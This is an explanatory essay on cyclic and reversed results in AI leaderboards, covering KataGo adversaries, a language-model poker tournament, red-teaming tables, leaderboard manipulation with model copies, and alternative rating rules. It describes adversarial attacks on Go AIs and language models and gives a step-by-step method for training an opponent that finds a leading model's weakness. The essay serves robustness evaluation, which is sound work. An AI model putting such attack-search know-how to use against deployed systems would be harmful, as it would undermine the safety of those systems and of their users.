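From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

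In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
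| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defender | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The last row covers a test of the theory that KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches, caused the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a transformer instead, and it had the same weakness.

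The nine-round defence best shows what a comparison table can miss. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new defender beat all the earlier adversaries, and the new adversaries generally beat the earlier defenders. Because the newer program tended to win, the results form an almost perfect order, with little or no sign of a cycle. Yet the final defender, despite an excellent record against every previous adversary, often lost to the next one.

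The defences did make attacks harder, and so did more search. FAR.AI, the research group that ran these tests, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack they already had took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

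The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since. In July 2026 the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. His win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). He seems to have won by ordinary strong play instead of the cyclic attack, so the match is weak evidence about whether KataGo still has that weakness.

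### Poker on Game Arena

The last-placed model in Game Arena's poker tournament beat two models that finished above it, even though nobody had designed it as an opponent for them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten language models play two-player Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair. The models played in sequences of 100 hands and saw the full history of the sequence so that they could adapt to each other. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played each set of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time.

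The official ranking uses big blinds won per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also report the percentage of matches each model won against each opponent.

| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | Beat all nine opponents, with 57 to 76% |
| o3 | +29.7 | Lost only to GPT-5.2, and tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
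| Grok 4 | +27.1 | Beat only three opponents |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | Lost to GPT-5 mini, with 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | Lost to GPT-5 mini, with 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | Beat only the two Gemini models |

GPT-5.2 can't be part of a cycle, because it beat every other model. For GPT-5 mini to be part of one, a Gemini model must have beaten one of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.2 and o3 beat both Gemini models, so the only candidates are Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and DeepSeek V3.2. The match percentages the paper discusses don't cover the ten matchups between these five models and the two Gemini models, so they don't establish a cycle.

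I think there is probably a cycle. Without one, neither Gemini model could have beaten any opponent except the other Gemini model, yet Gemini 3 Flash finished with a profit. Grok 4's record also suggests a cycle. It beat GPT-5 mini and only two other opponents, so unless those two were the Gemini models, at least one Gemini model tied with or beat Grok 4.

Each link in the cycle also needs to be tested for luck. If a match is one sequence of 100 hands, each pair played 200 matches. GPT-5 mini's 65% win rate against Gemini 3 Pro would then be very unlikely to be luck, but its 55% against Gemini 3 Flash could easily be.

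Every link in a cycle has to use the same measure, either matches won or chips won. So Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini don't form a cycle just because Gemini 3 Pro ranks higher on chips in the official ranking and loses to GPT-5 mini on matches in these results. A model can win most of its matches and still lose chips overall. If it wins 65 of 100 matches by 20 big blinds each and loses the other 35 by 100 each, it is down 2,200 big blinds, or 22 per 100 hands. The official figures are also averages over nine opponents, so they don't show who won chips from whom.

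Those averages depend heavily on GPT-5 mini. It accounts for 68% of the net losses among the four models that lost money, so a model could rise in the ranking just by winning more from it than the others did. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini and finished third on chips, despite beating only three opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's high total to large wins in favourable matchups.

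GPT-5 mini may have done well against Gemini 3 Pro because of how the two models play. When first to act, GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands, which strong opponents punished. But Gemini 3 Pro folded to such raises 44% of the time, more than any other model, so constant raising would win many small pots from it. The paper doesn't test this explanation, though frequent folding is a specific weakness that an opponent could learn to target.

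### When attackers face models

A table of red-teaming results pairs attackers with models, and each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The equivalent of a cycle is a reversal, in which one attacker succeeds more often against the first model and another succeeds more often against the second, so which model looks safer depends on the attacker.

In this invented example, five attackers each make the same number of attempts against two models.

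| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model M** | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | 8.8% |
| **Model N** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

M has the lower mean, so it would rank as safer. It is safer by a factor of ten against the first four attackers, but four times as vulnerable against the fifth.

The mean is the right measure only if real attacks use each method in the same proportion as the test. M is safer as long as attacker 5's method makes up less than 23% of attacks. But attackers choose their methods, and once attacker 5's method becomes known, most will choose it. If attempts are independent, five tries with that method succeed at least once 92% of the time against M and 41% against N.

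No attack in the table succeeds more than half the time, so the table contains no cycle of majority wins like the four-member ones in the section on counting. Because of the reversal, though, giving each attacker and each model a single score can't fit the table exactly. An exact fit would require the difference in log-odds between M and N to be the same for every attacker, but here it changes sign. The best-fitting scores predict that attacker 5 succeeds against M 24% of the time, compared with 40% in the table, and that each of the other attackers succeeds against M 5% of the time, compared with 1%.

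Published tables contain real cases of opponents that beat a top-ranked model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the success rates of four automated attackers against a Qwen model before and after safety training with either Self-RedTeam or AdvGame, the paper's own method.

| Defending model | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
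| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame is far safer against three of the attackers, but Self-RedTeam is slightly safer against GCG. AdvGame's training focused on attacks written in readable language, such as those from PAIR and TAP, so a weaker result against GCG makes sense. But the gap against GCG is only 1.9 percentage points, and with 300 prompts per cell its standard error would be about 3.5 points, so it could easily be noise.

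The order of the attackers changes much more clearly. GCG is the most successful attacker against the original model and the least successful against Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam is still the safer of the two models, because it does better against all four attackers. But someone who tested only with the attacker that did best against the original model would use GCG, and would greatly overestimate how much Self-RedTeam's training had helped against the other three.

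Attackers and defenders can take turns succeeding simply because both sides keep improving, so this pattern alone doesn't show a reversal. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) follows attackers and defenders of simulated robots through eight generations. New attacks defeat old defences, countermeasures recover some of the loss, and in generations 5 and 6 the attackers begin to target the new defence itself. To test for a reversal, researchers have to replay old attacks against new defences, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. An old attack that works again after a later defence had stopped it would be evidence of one. As a further control, at least in its humanoid tests, the robot study runs each attack with no defence present and excludes any that fail, so that the defence isn't credited with stopping them.

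### Leaderboards that rate attackers and models together

Red-teaming sites have a practical reason to rate both sides at once. If the best attackers happen to choose one model, its raw success rate will make it look unsafe. RedTeam Arena, where players try to get a model to produce a target phrase, deals with this by ranking models, phrases and players jointly. Arena describes the method as an extension of Bradley-Terry in which several components on each side add up to that side's strength. In the simplest form, the log-odds that player $a$ gets phrase $t$ out of model $m$ would be

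$$\ell_{atm}=s_a+e_t-r_m$$

where $s_a$ is the player's skill, $e_t$ is how easy the phrase is to obtain, and $r_m$ is the model's resistance. A model then loses little credit for failing against a skilled player on an easy phrase.

The formula is additive, so it treats the same models as difficult for every player and can't represent a reversal. When a player discovers one model's particular weakness, the player's overall skill score rises and the model's score falls a little, but the ranking doesn't show that the two changes are connected. An analyst could add a term for each combination of attacker and model, and test whether it predicts attempts left out of the fit. Publishing the success rates for each attacker or type of attack is simpler.

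According to Arena, RedTeam Arena also updates its scores after each attempt, as in sequential Elo. A newly discovered attack would therefore lower a model's score while players were using it. Once they stopped, the score could recover even if nobody had fixed the weakness.

### Searching for a new opponent

A search for the opponent that beats a leader can start with the existing data, but it shouldn't stop there.

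1. **Set the rules.** Fix the version of the leader, the judge or game rules, and how much computing each side may use per move or answer. Decide in advance what counts as a success, such as a win rate above 50% that passes a test at the 5% level.
2. **List the upsets.** For each of the leader's opponents, compare the observed result with the one predicted from all the other pairs. For A, this puts E first, with a gap of 2.4 in log-odds. Include matchups the leader still wins by much less than predicted, because a related opponent may do better.
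3. **Retest them on fresh data.** The worst of many results is usually partly bad luck. If a leader truly beats each of 20 opponents 55% of the time and meets each one 200 times, its lowest observed win rate will average about 48%.
4. **Try opponents outside the table.** Older versions, small models and specialists are all worth testing, even if their ratings are low. KataGo's adversary would have been near the bottom of any ordinary Go ranking, and a tournament that matched players of similar strength would never have paired the two.
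5. **Train an opponent.** Freeze the leader and train only the challenger, beginning with weaker versions of the leader if they are available. Use several starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack.
6. **Test the result against others.** Freeze the new opponent and run it against the leader on fresh games or prompts, then against ordinary competitors. If it beats them too, it may simply be a stronger model. If it loses to them, it has found a specific weakness in the leader and completed a cycle.

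*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a fixed agent plays badly. It doesn't require training an opponent, so it can be much faster, but a weakness it finds only matters if a real opponent can create that situation.

When a judge decides the winner, a challenger trained to win votes may learn what the judge likes instead of what the leader does badly. Step 6 should therefore include a second judge of a different kind. In safety tests, the challenger is an attacker, and the final step is to run it against other models to see whether they share the leader's weakness.

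Finding an opponent that beats the model gives a lower bound on its exploitability, but failing to find one gives no upper bound, however many games the search includes. After the first adversary lost 1,000 games in a row to the repaired KataGo, one could be 95% confident that this adversary's win rate was below about 0.3%. Other opponents could still do much better, and the next adversary won every game against the same program playing without search. Ordinary use hadn't exposed the weakness either. Go enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploit.

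One failed training run also doesn't mean that training can't work. A separately trained adversary stalled at a 4% win rate against the defender from the nine-round experiment when the defender used 4,096 visits. The adversary from the final round won 42% of its games against the same defender at 65,536 visits, although the extra visits should have made the defender harder to beat. Several other adversaries in that experiment also did badly against the defenders they trained on, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the training had got stuck, not that those defenders were any safer.

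A failed search gives a rough lower bound on the compute an attack needs, at least for the method tried. If a challenger trained with 10% as much compute as the leader still loses, an attacker using the same method will probably need more than that. Tseng and colleagues treat the compute needed for an attack as one of three measures of robustness. The other two are whether the program makes losing blunders that a human wouldn't, and whether extra compute during play lets it overcome its weaknesses. An evaluator who finds no winning opponent should therefore report the methods tried, the number of separate attempts, the compute used and the best win rate any challenger reached.

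## Choosing and reporting a ranking when cycles remain

The order of two models can depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. As the first section explained, when results are exactly additive, this happens only by chance in the votes. Otherwise, no single set of scores fits every matchup, so the scores are a compromise that shifts whenever a model is added.

In the invented table, one extra copy of E put B narrowly ahead of A. A second copy widens B's lead to 782 wins to A's 698. A third moves A below C, and a seventh moves it below D, although A still beats B, C and D head to head. Ranking by average log-odds is only slightly harder to upset. The first copy of E ties A and B, and the second puts B ahead.

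Elo scores can misstate win rates even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which P beats Q 55% of the time, Q beats R 52% of the time and P beats R 90% of the time. An Elo fit to these three results predicts that P beats R 78% of the time. With ten copies of Q in the field, the prediction drops to 63%. The order is still right, but anyone who relied on the scores would badly underestimate how often P beats R.

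### Copied models on Arena

The 15-place gain that Fleisig and colleagues achieved with ten copies of a well-chosen model was exceptional. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average over the 55 models was 2.74. They found the best model to copy by trying each one. The most useful model to copy loses to the promoted model but beats the promoted model's rivals. When they also added votes on prompts in the promoted model's best language, the largest gain rose to 45 places.

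These figures may overstate what a real copy would achieve, because each simulated copy duplicated the original's votes exactly, including its lucky wins and unlucky losses. A real copy would receive new votes, and some of that luck would average out.

Ordinary entrants have similar but smaller effects. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time and compared the order of the remaining models with their order in the full ranking. A family's presence moved other models by up to four places. Removing a family also removes many votes, which makes the scores noisier, so they repeated the test by removing the same number of votes at random. Random removal explained some of the movement but not all of it. For 38% of models, including or removing one other model gave a bigger boost than random removal could.

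Elections have the same problem. With an even schedule, Bradley-Terry ranks models by total wins, much like the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival placed lower on a ballot. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have found cases where strategic nominations worked there. Nauru gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and strategic nomination seems far less effective under that system.

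Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's rule to leaderboards. They first ranked models by their head-to-head record, then gave each win by the model in place $r$ the weight

$$w=(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary fit, while $\beta=1$ makes a win by the tenth-placed model count a tenth as much as a win by the first. The reweighting limited the most extreme manipulation, cutting the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They also suggest a simpler defence, which is to refuse to list many similar models at once.

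A developer can also submit copies of the model it wants to promote. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chris Hays and colleagues, *Strategic candidacy in generative AI arenas*, on how providers can benefit from doing this. Even without a cycle or misfit, a developer can benefit from noise by advertising only the highest-scoring copy. If ten identical entries each have a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest-scoring one will finish about 8 points above its true score on average. That would be worth several places on a leaderboard whose top ten fit within 15 points.

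### Rank changes from near-ties

A ranking can also change when only a handful of votes separates two models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. Both were losses by second-placed GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved into first. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues found that how easily two models change places depends largely on the gap between their scores.

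Readers already get a warning about much of this from confidence intervals. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared two standards for saying that one model has overtaken another. The first requires only a higher score, while the second requires the model's whole confidence interval to lie above the other's. Meeting the second standard took about 13 times as many changed votes on average, though often still well under 1% of the total.

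The invented table shows that sensitivity to changed votes is a separate problem from dependence on entrants. Putting B ahead of A by changing votes would require reversing 33 of the 200 comparisons between them, or 1.65% of all 2,000 votes in the table. A's lead is therefore fairly safe from miscounted or careless votes, but adding a single new entrant overturns it. Collecting more votes per pair would make A's lead over B even safer from voting errors but would not reduce its dependence on entrants.

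Some published tests remove an entrant and shrink the sample at the same time. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena votes, along with all its comparisons, which made up 6.2% of the votes. As a result, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Removing the same number of votes at random, as Fleisig and colleagues did, is a simple way to see how much of such a shift comes from the smaller sample.

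### Other ways to rank the same table

Bradley-Terry is one of several ways to turn a comparison table into a ranking. The rules below come mostly from voting theory, where cycles have been a known problem since Condorcet.

| Rule | Invented table | With one copy of E added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A, B, C, E, D | B, A, C, D, E |
| Copeland | A and B tie, then C, then D and E tie | B, then A and C tie, then D, then E |
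| Ranked pairs | A, B, C, D, E | No change |
| Top cycle | All five in one group | No change |
| Worst matchup | A, B, then C and E tie, then D | No change |
| Nash averaging | A, B and E tie, then C, then D | No change |

("No change" means that the original five keep their order and the copy finishes level with E.)

Copeland's rule gives a model one point for each opponent it beats and half a point for each tie. A and B both beat three opponents, so they share first place. If some model beats all the others, Copeland always puts it first. Bradley-Terry doesn't guarantee this, as Xing's three-item example showed. But adding a copy of a model can change which model Copeland puts first. B beats E and A loses to it, so adding a second E puts B ahead by four points to three.

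Ranked pairs also uses the margins. The analyst sorts the results from most to least lopsided and accepts them one at a time, skipping any that would close a cycle with those already accepted. In the invented table, A's win over B and B's win over E are both more lopsided than E's win over A, so the analyst accepts them first and then skips E's win because it would close a cycle. The other nine results give the order A, B, C, D, E. Lanctot and colleagues define the margin as wins minus losses, which works when every pair has met equally often. On a leaderboard with uneven votes, this definition would put a 55% win rate over 10,000 votes ahead of a 90% win rate over 200, so sorting by win rate or log-odds would be better.

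The top cycle is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. It does not order the models within the group. Any such group that contains A must also contain E, which beats A, and therefore B, C and D, which beat E. The top cycle therefore includes all five models, even D, which beats only E. If E had won 99 of its 200 comparisons with A instead of 120, the top cycle would have been A alone. The rule does not hide cycles, but a single upset near the top can make it useless as a ranking.

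Ranking models by worst matchup, meaning their lowest win rate against any single opponent, puts A first at 40%, followed by B at 31%. Adding an exact copy of an existing opponent doesn't change this ranking, because it only repeats a win rate already in the table. But a new opponent can change it a lot. For example, adding a specialist that beat A 90% of the time and lost to everyone else would move A to last place. Whether that is a fault depends on what the ranking is for.

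All these rules except Bradley-Terry work best when every pair of models has been compared. Bradley-Terry can estimate a missing result from the others, which is one reason it suits large leaderboards. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to rank pairs of teammates instead of single models in Game Arena's Werewolf tournament, but the eight models formed 28 pairs, and 48% of the matchups between those pairs had no results. Copeland's rule produced several ties, including one among the top three, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't rank the pairs with confidence. If a leaderboard is incomplete, it makes more sense to run all the comparisons among the top ten or so models and apply these rules only to them.

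### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating method in which adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings. It treats the comparison table as a game in which two players each secretly choose a model. Each player's payoff is the log-odds that their model beats the opponent's. Players may choose at random, setting the probability of each model. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their probabilities. A model's rating is its average log-odds against opponents drawn with the equilibrium probabilities.

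For the invented table, we can find the equilibrium by hand. C does worse than B against every opponent, by exactly 0.4, and D does worse than B by 0.8. Neither player would therefore ever choose C or D. That leaves A, B and E, with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $e$. The game is the same for both players, so neither can expect to come out ahead, and each of the three models must average exactly zero against the mixture:

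- A: $0.8b-0.4e=0$, so $e=2b$
- B: $-0.8a+1.2e=0$, so $a=1.5e=3b$
- E: $0.4a-1.2b=0$, which also gives $a=3b$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $6b=1$. They are 1/2 for A, 1/6 for B, 1/3 for E and 0 for C and D. The ratings are 0 for A, B and E, −0.4 for C and −0.8 for D.

In a three-way cycle, each model's weight is proportional to the log-odds of the result between the other two. A has the largest weight because B beats E by the widest margin. E ranks fourth in the Bradley-Terry fit, but it gets a third of the weight because it is the only model that beats A. If someone enters a copy of E, the two copies split that third and every rating stays the same.

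When several equilibria exist, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). This makes the answer unique, but a small change in the data can still change it sharply. Suppose E had beaten A by 101 to 99. A, B and E would still share first place with ratings of 0. If two of E's votes had gone to A instead, A would beat every other model, all the weight would move to A, and each model's rating would become its log-odds against A alone. E would be second at −0.02, and B would fall to third at −0.8, even though neither vote involved B.

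### The dispute over game-theoretic ratings

Balduzzi and colleagues value indifference to copies because nobody can tell in advance which entrants or tasks are redundant. Two programs with different names and designs may play in the same way, and two benchmarks may test the same skill. In one of their examples, three programs beat each other in a circle 99% of the time, and all have an average log-odds of zero. A copy of the third raises the second to 1.15 and lowers the first to −1.15, although no program has become any better or worse. With Nash averaging, organisers could include every available program and task without having to decide which ones duplicate others. (Copies still change the ratings in multidimensional Elo, from the same paper, as Lanctot and colleagues point out.)

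The method also applies to benchmarks on which each program is scored alone. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks programs and the other picks the tasks hardest for them. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari games, the human tied with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the programs looked better than humans on average because the collection had too many games that suited programs.

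Lanctot and colleagues object that in Nash averaging, the player who picks tasks ignores most of the data. When they ran it on eight agents and 54 Atari games, the equilibrium gave weight to only four games. After they added a human and an agent that acted at random, it again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents on eight tasks, 86.5% of the weight went to a web-shopping task, the only one on which GPT-4 didn't come first, and the rest went to one other task. Under these weights, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo, although it beat every other model by their count of tasks won.

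Their second objection is that evaluators lose control over how much each task counts. If copying a task can't change the result, an evaluator can't make a task count double by including it twice. A hospital might care far more about drug interactions than about billing codes, but the equilibrium weights would not depend on that. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They also warn that the method is only as good as the data and that its adversarial view won't suit every purpose.

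The two sides disagree more about copied tasks than about copied models. Lanctot and colleagues also want a ranking that near-duplicate models can't change, and they list three rules that achieve this: ranked pairs, a related method called Schulze, and maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is also an equilibrium of a game, but the payoff is wins minus losses instead of log-odds. For the invented table, it gives A a 48% chance of selection, E 34% and B 18%. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove every model with a nonzero chance of selection, solve the game again for the rest, and repeat. This puts A, B and E on the top level, C on the next and D on the last.

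They favour maximal lotteries because these avoid a conflict between two reasonable demands: a model that beats all the others should come first, and a model that wins on two separate sets of votes should also win when the sets are combined. Both demands can be met, but only by a rule that sometimes returns a lottery over models instead of a definite winner.

Indifference to copies seems clearly desirable for head-to-head tables, since hardly anyone enters a model twice to show that it matters more. It is often a mistake for tasks, because an evaluator may have good reasons for including five coding tests and one poetry test. The objection about discarded data still applies in part to head-to-head tables. In the invented example, the ratings of A, B and E depend entirely on their results against each other, and their 1,200 comparisons with C and D have no effect.

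### The equilibrium rating in Werewolf

Game Arena uses a game-theoretic rating as its official measure for Werewolf. A model's chance of winning depends heavily on whether it plays as a werewolf, seer, doctor or ordinary villager. To calculate the rating, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used a method that Siqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025. Like Nash averaging, it aims to prevent a model from ranking highly just by doing well in common but easy situations.

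The rating comes from a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a role. Each model player's payoff is its model's win rate in that role minus the other model's. The role player's payoff is the size of that difference, so it favours roles that separate the models. A Nash equilibrium might put all its weight on one role and magnify the noise in that role's results. The method therefore uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a choice to each player and no player gains by ignoring it. It picks the correlated equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly, and it shrinks win-rate differences that are too noisy to trust. A model's rating is how much better or worse it does, on average, than its opponents when opponents and roles are drawn from the equilibrium.

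| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

Elo and the equilibrium rating give the same order, and so do Copeland's rule and ranked pairs. Copeland's rule and ranked pairs had to agree because the full results contain no cycle, and both rules follow the majorities when there is none. Elo's agreement with them is more informative, since Elo can depart from the majorities even without a cycle. But a tournament without cycles can't show which rule handles cycles best. The equilibrium rating has a practical advantage here because it splits a model's result by role, showing, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and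 Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the seer, who has to share secret information without attracting suspicion.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

Bradley-Terry is usually a good starting point for predicting a typical matchup. Bakshi and colleagues found that more flexible statistical models barely improved predictions on Arena. If two AI models have met many times, their direct record is a better predictor than any fitted score. Organisers can protect the fit from copies by giving each family of near-identical models a fixed total weight. If E and its copies together count as one opponent, the fit is the same as before the copies were added, and A stays first.

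When only the order matters, a cruder rule than Elo may predict it better. Lanctot and colleagues used results from 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, to predict the finishing order in held-out games. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo, while the Borda count made significantly more than Elo. They suggest that Copeland may have an advantage because its scores don't also have to predict win rates. The players averaged only about four games each, so the result may not carry over to leaderboards with hundreds of votes per pair.

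Someone choosing one model to deploy should first look for a model that beats all the realistic alternatives. If there is one, every rule in the table except Bradley-Terry puts it first, and its lead doesn't depend on which other models are included. If there isn't, the answer depends on the shortlist. Between A and E alone, the votes favour E. With B also available, each of the three loses to one of the others. In A's worst matchup, 60% of voters prefer the other model, compared with 69% for B and 77% for E. A is therefore the safest choice, but differences in price or speed could easily outweigh preferences of this size. Running the shortlisted models on one's own prompts would help more than changing the voting rule, since the cycle may come from a mix of tasks different from the buyer's.

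A game tournament is different because an opponent can choose its model in response. If the rules allow it, a team can pick its model at random with the maximal-lottery probabilities, which guarantee at least an even chance against any single model in the table. A team using the Nash weights would win only 49.5% of games against E, because those weights balance log-odds instead of win rates.

A ranking is not enough to certify a model as safe, because the safest of ten models may still be unsafe. Certification needs a fixed limit on how often attacks may succeed, applied to the most successful attacker. Averages across attackers are especially easy to distort. In the previous section's red-teaming example, Model M had a mean of 8.8% despite failing 40% of the time against one attacker. Adding ten more attackers identical to the first attacker in that example would lower the mean to 3.6%,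 but M would be no safer and its worst result would still be 40%. Even that figure covers only the attackers in the test, so a certificate should also state how hard the testers searched for new ones.

### What a leaderboard should publish

Before publishing, organisers can test how much the order depends on the entrants by refitting the scores with each model left out and then with each model counted twice. Both tests are necessary because, in the invented table, A stays first whichever other model they leave out, and only counting E twice reveals the problem. They should repeat the refits on resampled votes, because counting a model twice also doubles the weight of any chance results in its votes. If the order is fragile, Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest reporting it more cautiously, collecting more votes where they matter most, or delaying the update.

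With the following five items, readers could check the ranking themselves or apply another rule.

- The full comparison table, with wins, losses and ties for every pair, exact model versions, and blanks where two models never met.
- A test of whether one score per model fits. For the invented table, the misfit is 158, and noise alone would average about 6.
- The cyclic share, or the part of the results that no set of scores can reproduce, next to the share expected from noise. Here it is 43% against about 1%.
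- Every confirmed upset, meaning a win by a lower-ranked model that remains significant after correction for the number of pairs. Here E beats A and D beats E, both by 120 to 80.
- Each model's worst matchup, with the number of comparisons behind it. For A, this is 80 wins in 200 against E.
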